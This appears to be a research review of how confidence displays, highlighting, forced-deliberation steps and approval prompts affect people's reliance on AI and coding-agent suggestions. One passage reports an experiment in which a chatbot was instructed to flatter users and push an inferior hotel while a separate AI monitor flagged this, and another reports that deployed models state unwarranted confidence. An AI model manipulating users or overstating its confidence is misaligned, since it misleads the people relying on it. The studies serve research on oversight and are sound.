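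A language model's internal confidence can be a fair guide to which of its answers are wrong, even when readers can't tell from what it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well the confidence of three models and of people reading their answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In two experiments, 301 people each read 40 answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its possible outputs.

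The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, and on the multiple-choice questions they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models' AUC may be lower in everyday use, where their confidence is high for most answers.

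In the second experiment, the models wrote explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then kept only the judgements where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis with optimised cut-offs between the three levels of confidence, so a working product might gain less, although the exact cut-offs made little difference.

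However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on a doubtful answer. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A confidence display is more useful to someone who can check a doubtful answer, for example by running a test or opening a source.

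### Where the estimate comes from

A designer can calculate confidence from a model's internal probabilities, ask the model to state its confidence along with the answer, ask it afterwards whether the answer is true, or treat disagreement among several candidate answers as a sign of doubt. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that asking for confidence with the answer was competitive with methods that require more computation, and that asking afterwards worked better for some models than for others. It also found that repeated answers could agree on the same error.

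In the analysis, rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning could also move the scores enough to change which answers fell below a threshold. If an interface shows answers below 50% in red, editing a hidden prompt could change which answers are red. Designers should remeasure calibration and discrimination whenever they change the prompt or the model.

Stated confidence has also tended to be too high. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested publicly deployed models and found that, on average, 47% of their confident answers were wrong. The models seldom expressed doubt unless asked, even when they were wrong. One likely reason is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and the paper found that people prefer answers that don't express uncertainty.

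A code model can give a token (a word or piece of code) a low probability even when the token is not a mistake. When the model names a new variable, for example, it can choose among many good names, so each one is improbable. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared highlights on improbable tokens with highlights on tokens that an "edit model" predicted programmers would change. Thirty employees of a technology company each fixed three flawed Python completions that OpenAI's Codex model had produced in June 2022, one without highlights and one with each kind of highlighting. The two kinds covered about the same number of characters in total.

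| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a 10-minute limit | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Programmers who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers worked significantly faster when the system highlighted tokens likely to be edited than when it highlighted improbable tokens. The gain over no highlights was not quite significant, perhaps because the time limit hid part of it. Edits also became more focused. Programmers left 35% of the tokens marked by the edit model unchanged, compared with 54% of the same tokens without highlights. Highlighting improbable tokens barely changed what people edited, and several participants found these highlights distracting or ignored them. The differences in tests passed were not significant,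 so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of highlighting made the code more correct.

The edit model had a large advantage over anything a company could ship because other programmers had already corrected the same completions used in the experiment. Nine programmers made these corrections, six for each completion, and the model highlighted whatever at least four of the six had changed. The highlights therefore came close to showing participants the answers. In one task, the model highlighted a single stray "0" that the programmer only had to delete to pass the tests.

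A coding assistant could train a general edit model on records of how its users change accepted code. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that such records also include stylistic changes and omit flaws nobody noticed. If most programmers overlook a missing security check, the model will predict that the code around it needs no edits. Training on confirmed bugs or failed tests would avoid some of this problem but provide fewer examples.

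### Numbers and phrases

People respond strongly to expressions of doubt, and wording matters even between phrases a designer might treat as synonyms. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% when it began "I'm pretty confident it's".

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested phrases that express a model's uncertainty in an experiment with 404 people. First-person expressions of doubt ("I'm not sure, but...") reduced reliance on the model's wrong answers, and impersonal ones worked less well. Microsoft now includes first-person phrases in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

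People disagree about what confidence percentages mean, even though the numbers look more exact. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight chatbot users about displays such as "85% confidence". Some took this as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One participant thought that a very confident system had already double-checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." A high number would lead this participant to skip the checking that the display was meant to guide. A label such as "about 15 in 100 answers like this are wrong" is harder to misread in this way, though the study did not test it.

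Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people in the US a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence beside the sources expressing confidence or doubt. People rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 versus 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5).

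This seems to conflict with the strong effects of wording in the other experiments. One explanation is that each person in this study saw only one answer, while Steyvers and colleagues' participants saw confident and doubtful answers in turn and could compare them. This study also measured opinions about the chatbot, not whether people would act on its answer. Someone who rates an answer 3.6 out of 5 may still look up the dose before taking a drug.

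Displayed confidence can also affect how sure people feel about their own decisions. In the fact-checking study from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale) than when it was low (about 5.6), whichever type of explanation they saw. If the AI is certain but wrong, users may be less inclined to reconsider their decisions.

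### When the numbers are wrong

People rarely notice that a confidence display is miscalibrated. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 126 people chose which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

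| Average stated confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Showing confidence that was ten points too high or too low removed about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. People followed more wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and rejected more right advice when it was underconfident. Even after a round of practice, only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% with the underconfident one recognised the problem.

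In a second experiment, another 126 people learned during practice whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also received feedback on each answer and on the AI's overall performance. About three quarters now recognised when the AI was miscalibrated. But they lost trust in its predictions, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of its right answers. Their final accuracy was not significantly better than without this help. The participants seem to have concluded that the AI was unreliable. In principle, they could have adjusted for the error instead, for example by subtracting ten from numbers that were ten points too high. Designers should therefore correct the numbers before showing them, rather than rely on a notice that they are too high.

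Even if an underconfident display is as bad as an overconfident one in this experiment, it may still be the safer mistake where flaws do serious harm. It may also damage the product's reputation less. When Warren and colleagues revealed whether the chatbot had been right, a wrong answer reduced trust in it more if the chatbot had sounded confident than if it had sounded doubtful.

### The whole answer or one part

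A single confidence score for a whole answer doesn't show the user which parts to check. Programmers in a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues disliked such scores for this reason. One noted that with any score below 100%, they would still have to debug all the code. The programmers preferred highlights on specific parts, in a few shades at most, and almost all rejected exact numbers for each token as distracting.

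But more detail does not necessarily lead to more careful use. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web. One group saw no confidence information, another saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw individual words shaded red according to how improbable they were. The table converts the results into this section's terms.

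| Display | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 17% | 66% |
| One score | 45% | 23% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 48% | 18% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 43% | 11% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. People who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often, and the increase was about the same for right and wrong answers. The shading seems to have made people more willing to accept answers without helping them tell right from wrong ones. Perhaps seeing a few words in red made the rest of the answer seem reliable.

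People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no confidence information, and they also searched the web less. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised "all key information". But the scores came from the same model that had produced the wrong answers, so studying them was no substitute for checking an outside source.

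The comparison mixes several design choices. The word scores came from the model's internal probabilities, while the other scores came from asking the model, and each display had its own graphics. The researchers wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of real models, so they did not select the scores for quality. The results are therefore a reason for caution about adding current confidence estimates to a chatbot, but weak evidence about how well accurate word-level highlights could work.

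### Missing warnings

A display can show confidence on every output or only warn when confidence is low. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 experiment that compared the two. The 120 participants used an AI search tool to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. For one group, the tool coloured measurements green if the model gave them a probability above 50% and red otherwise. Another group saw only the red highlights, and a third saw plain text.

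The first two comparisons were easy, and all groups did well. On the third, the tool's first response often contained a wrong measurement, and 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 58% of those with both colours and 53% of those with red alone. The colours worked by prompting people to ask again. Among people who had requested the whole comparison in one query, 15 of the 31 with coloured results asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with at most two of the 19 with plain text. All 19 of those with plain text chose the wrong car.

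The experimental conditions favoured the colours because the researchers had given the model the true measurements for every query except the first one in the third task. Errors therefore mostly appeared in red, and a second query usually produced the right number. Outside the experiment, a model may repeat its error when asked again, and users may take the repetition as confirmation. The experiment had only one hard task, and the five-point difference between the two colour schemes amounts to about two people, so the results don't establish whether green highlights are worth adding. They also don't show what happens when a wrong number appears in green, or unmarked in a display that normally marks errors in red.

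That last case matters because users can read a missing warning as approval. Several programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study said they took unhighlighted code to be correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." Highlights also can't mark missing code. In the task with the stray "0", the completion failed to handle a special case, and three of the nine programmers who saw the edit model's highlights submitted code that passed the tests but still had this flaw. So did three of ten with the other highlights and two of eleven with none. These numbers are too small to show that the highlights caused the mistake, although the programmers who made it with the edit model's highlights submitted their code sooner.

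The programmers' edits show little sign of false reassurance. When the edit model marked some tokens, they left 87% of the unmarked ones unchanged. Without highlights, they left 79% of all tokens unchanged, but that figure includes the faulty tokens that the edit model would have marked. The published averages imply that these made up about 23% of the code, and excluding them raises the figure to about 87%. So people who said they trusted unmarked code apparently edited it about as often as people without highlights. This is a rough calculation from 30 programmers, who also had tests that showed when something was still wrong.

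Evidence from language models suggests that people treat an answer that expresses no doubt much like a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied heavily on answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. A chatbot that says "I'm not sure" only occasionally may therefore make the wrong answers it gives without that warning more believable, although the experiment did not test this directly.

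Some reassurance is justified. With the varied display described earlier, the flaw rate among the 900 suggestions with high confidence is 2.2%, less than half the overall rate of 5%. The danger is that users relax more than this warrants. The effect on the catch rate depends on three numbers:

catch rate = s × m + (1 − s) × u

where s is the share of flaws that the display marks, m is the share of marked flaws that users catch and u is the share of unmarked flaws that they catch. Suppose that users catch 40% of flaws without a display. With one, they catch 80% of marked flaws but only 10% of unmarked ones. If the display marks 60% of flaws, the catch rate rises to 52%. If it marks 30%, the catch rate falls to 31%, and users would be better off without it. In this example the display has to mark at least 43% of flaws to do any good.

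A test in which every seeded flaw carries a warning measures only m. Testers should also seed flaws that the display misses, in the same proportion as it misses real ones, and compare how often people catch the seeded flaws with and without the display.

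## Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think, wait or answer before they accept a suggestion. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. People can ignore an explanation or a confidence display, but they have to complete a forced step before they can accept a suggestion. Designers hope this will lead people to examine suggestions they would otherwise have accepted to save effort or because of their general impression of the AI.

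### Forms of forced deliberation

In an answer-first design, people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. The suggestion can't anchor their first judgement, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look at the case again. But answering first takes as much effort as working without AI, so the design suits tasks with short answers, such as a diagnosis or a verdict on a code change. It makes little sense for code completion, where the programmer would have to write the line first.

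A waiting design delays the suggestion so that people have time to form their own view. It doesn't require them to form one, and some will spend the time on something else.

An on-demand design hides the suggestion until the person asks for it. This may avoid the resistance people sometimes show to unrequested advice that contradicts their first idea. This design is the mildest way to make people think before they accept, because a single click reveals the suggestion.

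With a partial explanation, the AI supplies some of the reasoning and leaves the rest to the user. It might show every step of a calculation except the total. The user then has to do some of the work before adopting the answer, but may decide that the advice isn't worth the trouble.

In the last form, people answer a question about the suggestion, such as what an AI's plan assumes. A programmer who has to name an assumption behind a plan for moving a database might notice that the plan works only if nobody changes the data during the move. The question helps if it leads people to the part that contains the flaw.

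### An experiment with photographs of meals

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the first three forms with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, with about ten options for each choice. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised, suggested replacements, and estimated how much each would reduce carbohydrate and how similar it would taste.

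The AI was wrong in a quarter of cases. Each time, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one. Participants could catch this error by comparing the AI's list with the photograph.

Two simple designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also stated the AI's confidence when it was low. The three forced designs made participants answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table pools the results for each type of design and includes results for people who worked without AI.

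| | No AI | Shown immediately | Forced deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Agreed with the AI on the ingredient to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with the AI on the full replacement | – | 30% | 26% |
| Chose the best full replacement | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **All cases** | | | |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
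| Chose the best full replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forced deliberation reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient and more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong. But people without AI still did much better on those cases, and forced deliberation recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. Agreement on the full replacement fell slightly but not significantly, and overall performance did not improve. The three forced designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting.

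The averages give a rough idea of why overall performance stayed the same. Let x be the share of people who chose the right ingredient when the AI was right. For the designs that showed the suggestion immediately,

0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × x = 56%

so x is 72%. The same calculation for the forced designs gives 67%. In other words, forcing raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%, but it may also have raised the false rejection rate from about 28% to 33%. On these figures d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.5, which would mean that people became slightly better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, as well as more suspicious. The five-point rise in false rejections is within the margin of error, so this is only a plausible account.

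If the rise is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when flaws are common. It raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right, so the two effects balance when about 21% of suggestions are flawed. If the programmer with 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them flawed, responded the same way, they would judge about 10 more of the flawed suggestions correctly and about 48 more of the sound ones incorrectly. That could still be worthwhile if accepting a flawed suggestion does far more harm than rejecting a sound one.

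### Dislike and need for cognition

People rated the designs that forced them to think as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they did not find the task harder. They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, though neither difference was significant. Correlations across all the designs show that when the AI was wrong, people tended to do better with designs they liked and trusted less. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the designs that reduced overreliance the most were the least popular. The correlations support this more strongly than the group averages do.

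Designers who choose the interface users say they prefer may therefore pick the one that lets more flaws through. Ratings help predict whether people will tolerate a design, but they can't replace measuring the share of flaws people catch.

Buçinca and colleagues also examined need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Participants answered four questions about it, and the researchers split them at the median into high and low groups. The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong.

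| | High: shown immediately | High: forced | Low: shown immediately | Low: forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI on the ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Chose the best full replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped people who already enjoyed thinking hard, and warn that it could widen the gap between users. But both this group and the group that enjoyed it less became significantly better at choosing the right ingredient, with gains of 21 and 17 percentage points across the two groups. Only the group that enjoyed thinking hard improved significantly on the full replacement. That does not establish that the groups differed, and the researchers report no direct test of the difference.

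Surprisingly, people who enjoyed thinking accepted the AI's wrong suggestions more often than others did. Those who enjoyed it less were no better at finding the right ingredient, and often made a different mistake instead (38% of the time when the suggestion appeared immediately, compared with 16% for those who enjoyed thinking). A low rate of accepting wrong suggestions can therefore reflect poor performance on the task as well as careful checking.

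The high group trusted and liked the forced designs less than the simple ones, while the low group's ratings did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who are less inclined to think hard might accept stricter steps and benefit more from them. No experiment described here has tested that. Asking every user to fill in a personality questionnaire would be awkward in most products, so it is more practical to measure how often each user accepts seeded flaws.

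### Answering before seeing the suggestion

Earlier evidence favours having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they saw the recommendation after deciding alone. In two experiments published in 2024, people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI. Wrong support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging the case themselves.

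People who answer before seeing the AI's suggestion are less likely to switch to it when they are more confident in their own answer. Cohen and colleagues asked 27 master's students to solve visual pattern puzzles and rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before the AI's answer appeared. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, students switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% when it was highest. The odds of switching fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence, after adjustment for whether the student and the AI were right. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere.

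The students' average confidence was 3.66 out of 5, although only 37% of their first answers were correct, so confidence was a weak reason to keep an answer. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they still rejected its answer 35% of the time. An answer-first design can therefore encourage people to defend a mistake they would not have made if they had seen the suggestion immediately.

To check whether this is a problem, a tester can record people's confidence in their first answers and calculate how often they are right at each confidence level. If their most confident answers are right more often than the AI's answers on the same cases, committing to them protects good judgement. Otherwise, the interface should give people a way to check the disagreement, such as a test that one answer would pass and the other would fail.

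Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion offers little protection when the person and the AI make the same mistake. In an experiment with written cases, mental health professionals and psychology students were more inclined to accept an AI's recommendation when it matched their initial diagnosis. A doctor who reaches a wrong diagnosis and then sees the same one from the AI may become more certain of it. An interface that asks for a second look only when the two answers differ will miss these shared mistakes, so a tester should include flawed suggestions that match common human mistakes.

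### Leaving part of the work to the user

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people to answer two difficult LSAT questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers randomly assigned good or bad advice. One group saw ordinary advice with a recommended answer. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted. The fourth group's advice left out the answer. On LSAT questions it gave reasons for an option without naming it, and for the jars it omitted the last step of the calculation.

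The table shows how often people rejected advice that differed from their first answer. Bad advice here means advice that would not have improved that answer. For the jars, rejecting means not moving the estimate towards the advice at all. The d′ values come from the published averages.

| Advice | LSAT: bad rejected | LSAT: good rejected | LSAT: d′ | Jars: bad rejected | Jars: good rejected | Jars: d′ |
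|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44% | 34% | 0.3 | 15% | 9% | 0.3 |
| With a reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | 0.7 | 22% | 9% | 0.6 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.4 | 23% | 7% | 0.7 |
| With the answer left out | 63% | 42% | 0.5 | 43% | 33% | 0.3 |

Leaving out the answer reduced overreliance the most, but in the jar task people rejected far more good advice as well as far more bad advice, and their ability to tell the two apart (d′) stayed about the same. This group followed good and bad advice equally often (45% of the time), where following means moving more than halfway towards the advice. Many probably decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort. Relative to the time they spent on their first answer, people in this group also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw ordinary advice.

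The reminder to verify, which required no extra step, was the only design that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, and only on LSAT questions. This is weak evidence that reminders work, because the result was barely significant (p = 0.04), Bo and colleagues did not correct for their many comparisons, and each person answered only two LSAT questions. People also learn to ignore a message that never changes. Still, a reminder takes almost no effort, so a designer who wants to add a demanding step should first check that it works better than a reminder.

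None of the designs significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers. On LSAT questions, accuracy across all groups rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Because everyone answered first, including the group with ordinary advice, the experiment can't isolate the effect of doing so. Bo and colleagues point out that answering first may have forced people to deliberate. If so, the other designs had less overreliance to reduce than they would in a chatbot that answers immediately.

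Sander de Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations in 2025 and found, according to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but were less effective than complete ones. This fits the maze experiments, in which seeing the AI's whole path made a wrong answer easy to catch. Withholding part of a solution can make people think, but it can also hide the error. In code, leaving out a line for the programmer to fill in would be a poor choice if the line next to it is the most likely to be wrong.

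### Questions about an AI's plan

AI systems now often show a plan before they carry out a long task, and a flaw in the plan can affect everything that follows. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about such plans with 214 people. Each person reviewed an AI's plan and a draft based on it for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate flaw (a wrong step, a missing step or unnecessary steps), which the draft repeated.

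One group had to select a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed, either by choosing from a list or by writing their own answer. Another group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers counted a flaw as missed if a participant's feedback showed that they had accepted the plan or draft despite it.

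People who named an assumption missed the fewest flaws, and people who considered "what if" missed the most. Only the difference between these two groups was significant. People who named an assumption did not miss significantly fewer flaws than people who clicked "Proceed", and answering both questions was not significantly better than answering either one.

The direct comparison did not establish that the assumptions question worked better than no question, although the paper's abstract implies it did with the wording "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load". The group asked that question had the lowest rate of missed flaws, but with only 45 people in that group and 60 in the group without a question, the difference could be due to chance.

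Ghosh and colleagues' adjusted analysis adds to the doubt. Their statistical model, which accounts for differences between tasks and participants, estimated accuracy at 33% for the assumptions question, 52% for no question and 58% for "what if". This order is the reverse of the raw results, but they nevertheless describe the two analyses as consistent. For the comparison between the assumptions question and no question, they report p-values of 0.002 and 0.33 from different tests.

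One possible explanation is that the model predicted mistakes instead of correct judgements. This would also explain why people appear more accurate on tasks with seeded flaws in the model, although they were less accurate on them in the raw results. If the outcome was reversed, the adjusted results would support the assumptions question instead of counting against it. Someone would have to rerun the analysis to find out. For now, designers have some reason to ask about assumptions rather than "what if", but no firm evidence that either question is better than asking nothing.

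Two features of the experiment make its results hard to interpret. First, GPT-4o wrote a separate assumptions question for each step, with possible answers to choose from, while the "what if" questions followed a template. The assumptions question may have done better because it was more specific. Second, even the group without a question had to rate the plan twice and write feedback, with a possible bonus for good feedback. That is more encouragement to think than most products give, so the questions may have had little to add.

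Among 12 other people interviewed, a question helped one participant who had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When the interface asked about assumptions, they returned to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information missing from the source material. Another participant already had their own way of reviewing and complained that the "what if" question "interrupted my thought process". Six of the 12 preferred the assumptions question and four preferred "what if".

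A product could combine the question with something people can verify. For example, it could ask the programmer to confirm that nobody will change the database during the move, and show which programs can currently access it. The programmer could then check a fact rather than just guess what the AI had in mind. This wouldn't help with an assumption that neither the AI nor the programmer had thought of.

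### When forcing does not help

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared a warning that people could dismiss with one that required a written reply. In their experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to manipulate users at ten points, for example by flattering them or praising a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. In two groups, a separate AI watched the conversation, and an animated dog barked when the AI detected manipulation. One group could close the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

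People without warnings followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions. Those with the dismissible warning followed 53.7%, a significant reduction. Those who had to reply followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either other group. The extra effort of replying therefore brought no detectable benefit, though with 30 people per group, the results don't show that it did harm.

The replies had no minimum length and nobody checked their content, so people could type anything to continue. Based on the published error rates, they would have seen an average of about 13 warnings in 28 chatbot messages, roughly four of them at points where no manipulation was planned. With so many interruptions, people may have learned to get past the step quickly. A designer can check for this by measuring how long people take to reply and how often they repeat the same words.

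Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants. Three kinds of forced deliberation failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. This agrees with the warning by Buçinca and colleagues that forcing people to deliberate may help some less than others. A step that worked for photographs of meals may also not work for judging whether a patient will become violent. One likely reason is that people could check the AI's list of ingredients against the photograph, whereas a risk assessment may contain no visible error.

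### How much is due to the interruption

In 2022 the computer scientist Jessica Hullman wrote on a statistics blog that studies of forced deliberation tended to disappoint her. She argued that if people make better decisions as soon as something interrupts them, they probably weren't thinking in the first place. The problem then looks less interesting, and researchers learn little from the solution about how to support people who are already paying attention.

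Hullman acknowledged that this reaction was partly unfair, since the problems matter and an interruption may be one of the more effective remedies. But she urged caution about claims that a small nudge has a big effect. People can be careless for different reasons, and an average doesn't show how differently they respond. She expected the harder cases to be those where people do think but start from mistaken beliefs. She thought carefully designed constraints or procedures would be more useful in these cases than simply making people stop.

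The experiments support part of this criticism. When the AI was wrong in the meal experiment, people who were made to deliberate were still far less accurate than people without AI, so the interruption did not undo the suggestion's influence. Even without AI, people found the best full replacement for those meals only 18% of the time, which suggests that many could not have corrected the AI however long they thought. Similarly, a programmer who has never heard of SQL injection may stop, read a vulnerable database query carefully and still accept it.

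Ghosh and colleagues compared two questions that both interrupted people, yet the group that got one question missed significantly fewer flaws than the group that got the other. Interruption is therefore not the whole explanation, and what people have to think about may matter too.

Hullman also appears to have written a comment below the post that suggests using forced deliberation as a baseline for more complicated designs. Suppose a new explanation raises the catch rate from 40% to 55%. If a plain pause of the same length raises it to 53%, most of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. If the pause leaves the rate at 40%, the content of the explanation probably made the difference.

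Tests of forced questions need the same comparison. One group could answer a question about the suggestion, a second could wait for as long as the question takes, and a third could proceed immediately. Ghosh and colleagues had no waiting group, so even if answering a question had worked clearly better than clicking "Proceed", their study would not have shown that the wording of the question mattered.

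### Time and abandonment

A forced step takes time on every suggestion, whether sound or flawed. It pays for itself when

p × g × L > t + (1 − p) × h × R

where p is the share of suggestions that are flawed, g is the rise in the catch rate and L is the loss from accepting a flaw. On the other side, t is the time the step takes, h is the rise in the false rejection rate and R is the time lost when someone rejects a sound suggestion.

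For the programmer with 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them flawed, a 30-second wait on each suggestion would add more than eight hours of work and catch eight more flaws. This assumes that the wait raises the catch rate by 16 percentage points and the false rejection rate by 5, as it may have done in the meal experiment, and that a needless rejection wastes 30 seconds. The wait would be worthwhile only if each flaw took more than about 65 minutes to repair.

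The result changes if the wait applies only to suggestions likely to be wrong. In the example from the section on confidence displays, the system could identify 100 suggestions that contained 30 of the 50 flaws. Making people wait only on those would take 50 minutes and catch about five more flaws. This would save time overall if each uncaught flaw wasted more than about 11 minutes.

| | Wait on every suggestion | Wait on the 100 doubtful ones |
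|---|---|---|
| Share of these suggestions that are flawed | 5% | 30% |
| Total waiting time | 8 hours 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Extra flaws caught | 8 | about 5 |
| Repair time above which the wait pays | about 65 minutes | about 11 minutes |

Buçinca and colleagues recommend this kind of selective forcing, partly because people might tolerate an occasional step more easily than a constant one. The approach depends on a confidence estimate that is good at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. The other 20 flaws would receive no forced step, and users might take its absence as approval, as they may when a warning is missing.

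The system can also adapt to how much each person relies on the AI. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes one such system from the Harvard group behind the meal experiment. It uses probe questions to estimate how much someone will rely on the AI, then intervenes more with people who rely on it heavily. A code editor could make a similar estimate by occasionally planting flaws in its suggestions, and programmers who consistently caught them would see fewer forced steps. However, a few planted flaws per person give only a rough estimate, and someone who catches careless errors may still miss security flaws.

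A step that forces people to think protects nobody if they turn it off or stop using the product. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist interviewed by Communications of the ACM, said that in consumer products and routine decisions "users typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", even beneficial ones. He expected professionals in areas such as healthcare and law to be more willing to accept them. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement, and the experiments in this section can't confirm it because their participants were paid to complete the tasks and the forced steps were part of the job.

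A company could measure how often people abandon the forced step by randomly giving it to some users for several weeks and letting them turn it off. The results should include everyone who started, even those who turned the step off or left. If the step raises the catch rate from 36% to 52% but half of the users turn it off and return to their old habits, the average catch rate is only 44%. Leaving out the people who quit would make the design look better than it is, because those who keep a demanding step were probably already the most willing to check.

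## Asking people to approve an agent's plans and actions

When a programmer accepts an inline suggestion, all of the added text is on the screen, and deleting it undoes the decision. A coding agent works through a whole task by itself, reading and editing files and running commands. To fix a failing test, it may ask the programmer to approve first a plan, then edits to three files, then a dozen commands. Approving one of these requests, called approval prompts, permits an action whose effects may never appear in the finished code. For example, a command can delete a folder elsewhere on the computer while every test still passes.

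### What approval prompts show

| Prompt | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The intended steps, in ordinary language | The exact commands, and whether the agent will keep to the plan |
| File change | Old and new lines, usually side by side | What the new code does when it runs |
| Command | The text of the command | Which files it will read, change or delete |
| Use of an outside service | Sometimes only "Allow this action?" | What data the agent will send, and to whom |

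Approval prompts for plans and file changes contain the most information, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and commercial agents. But most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

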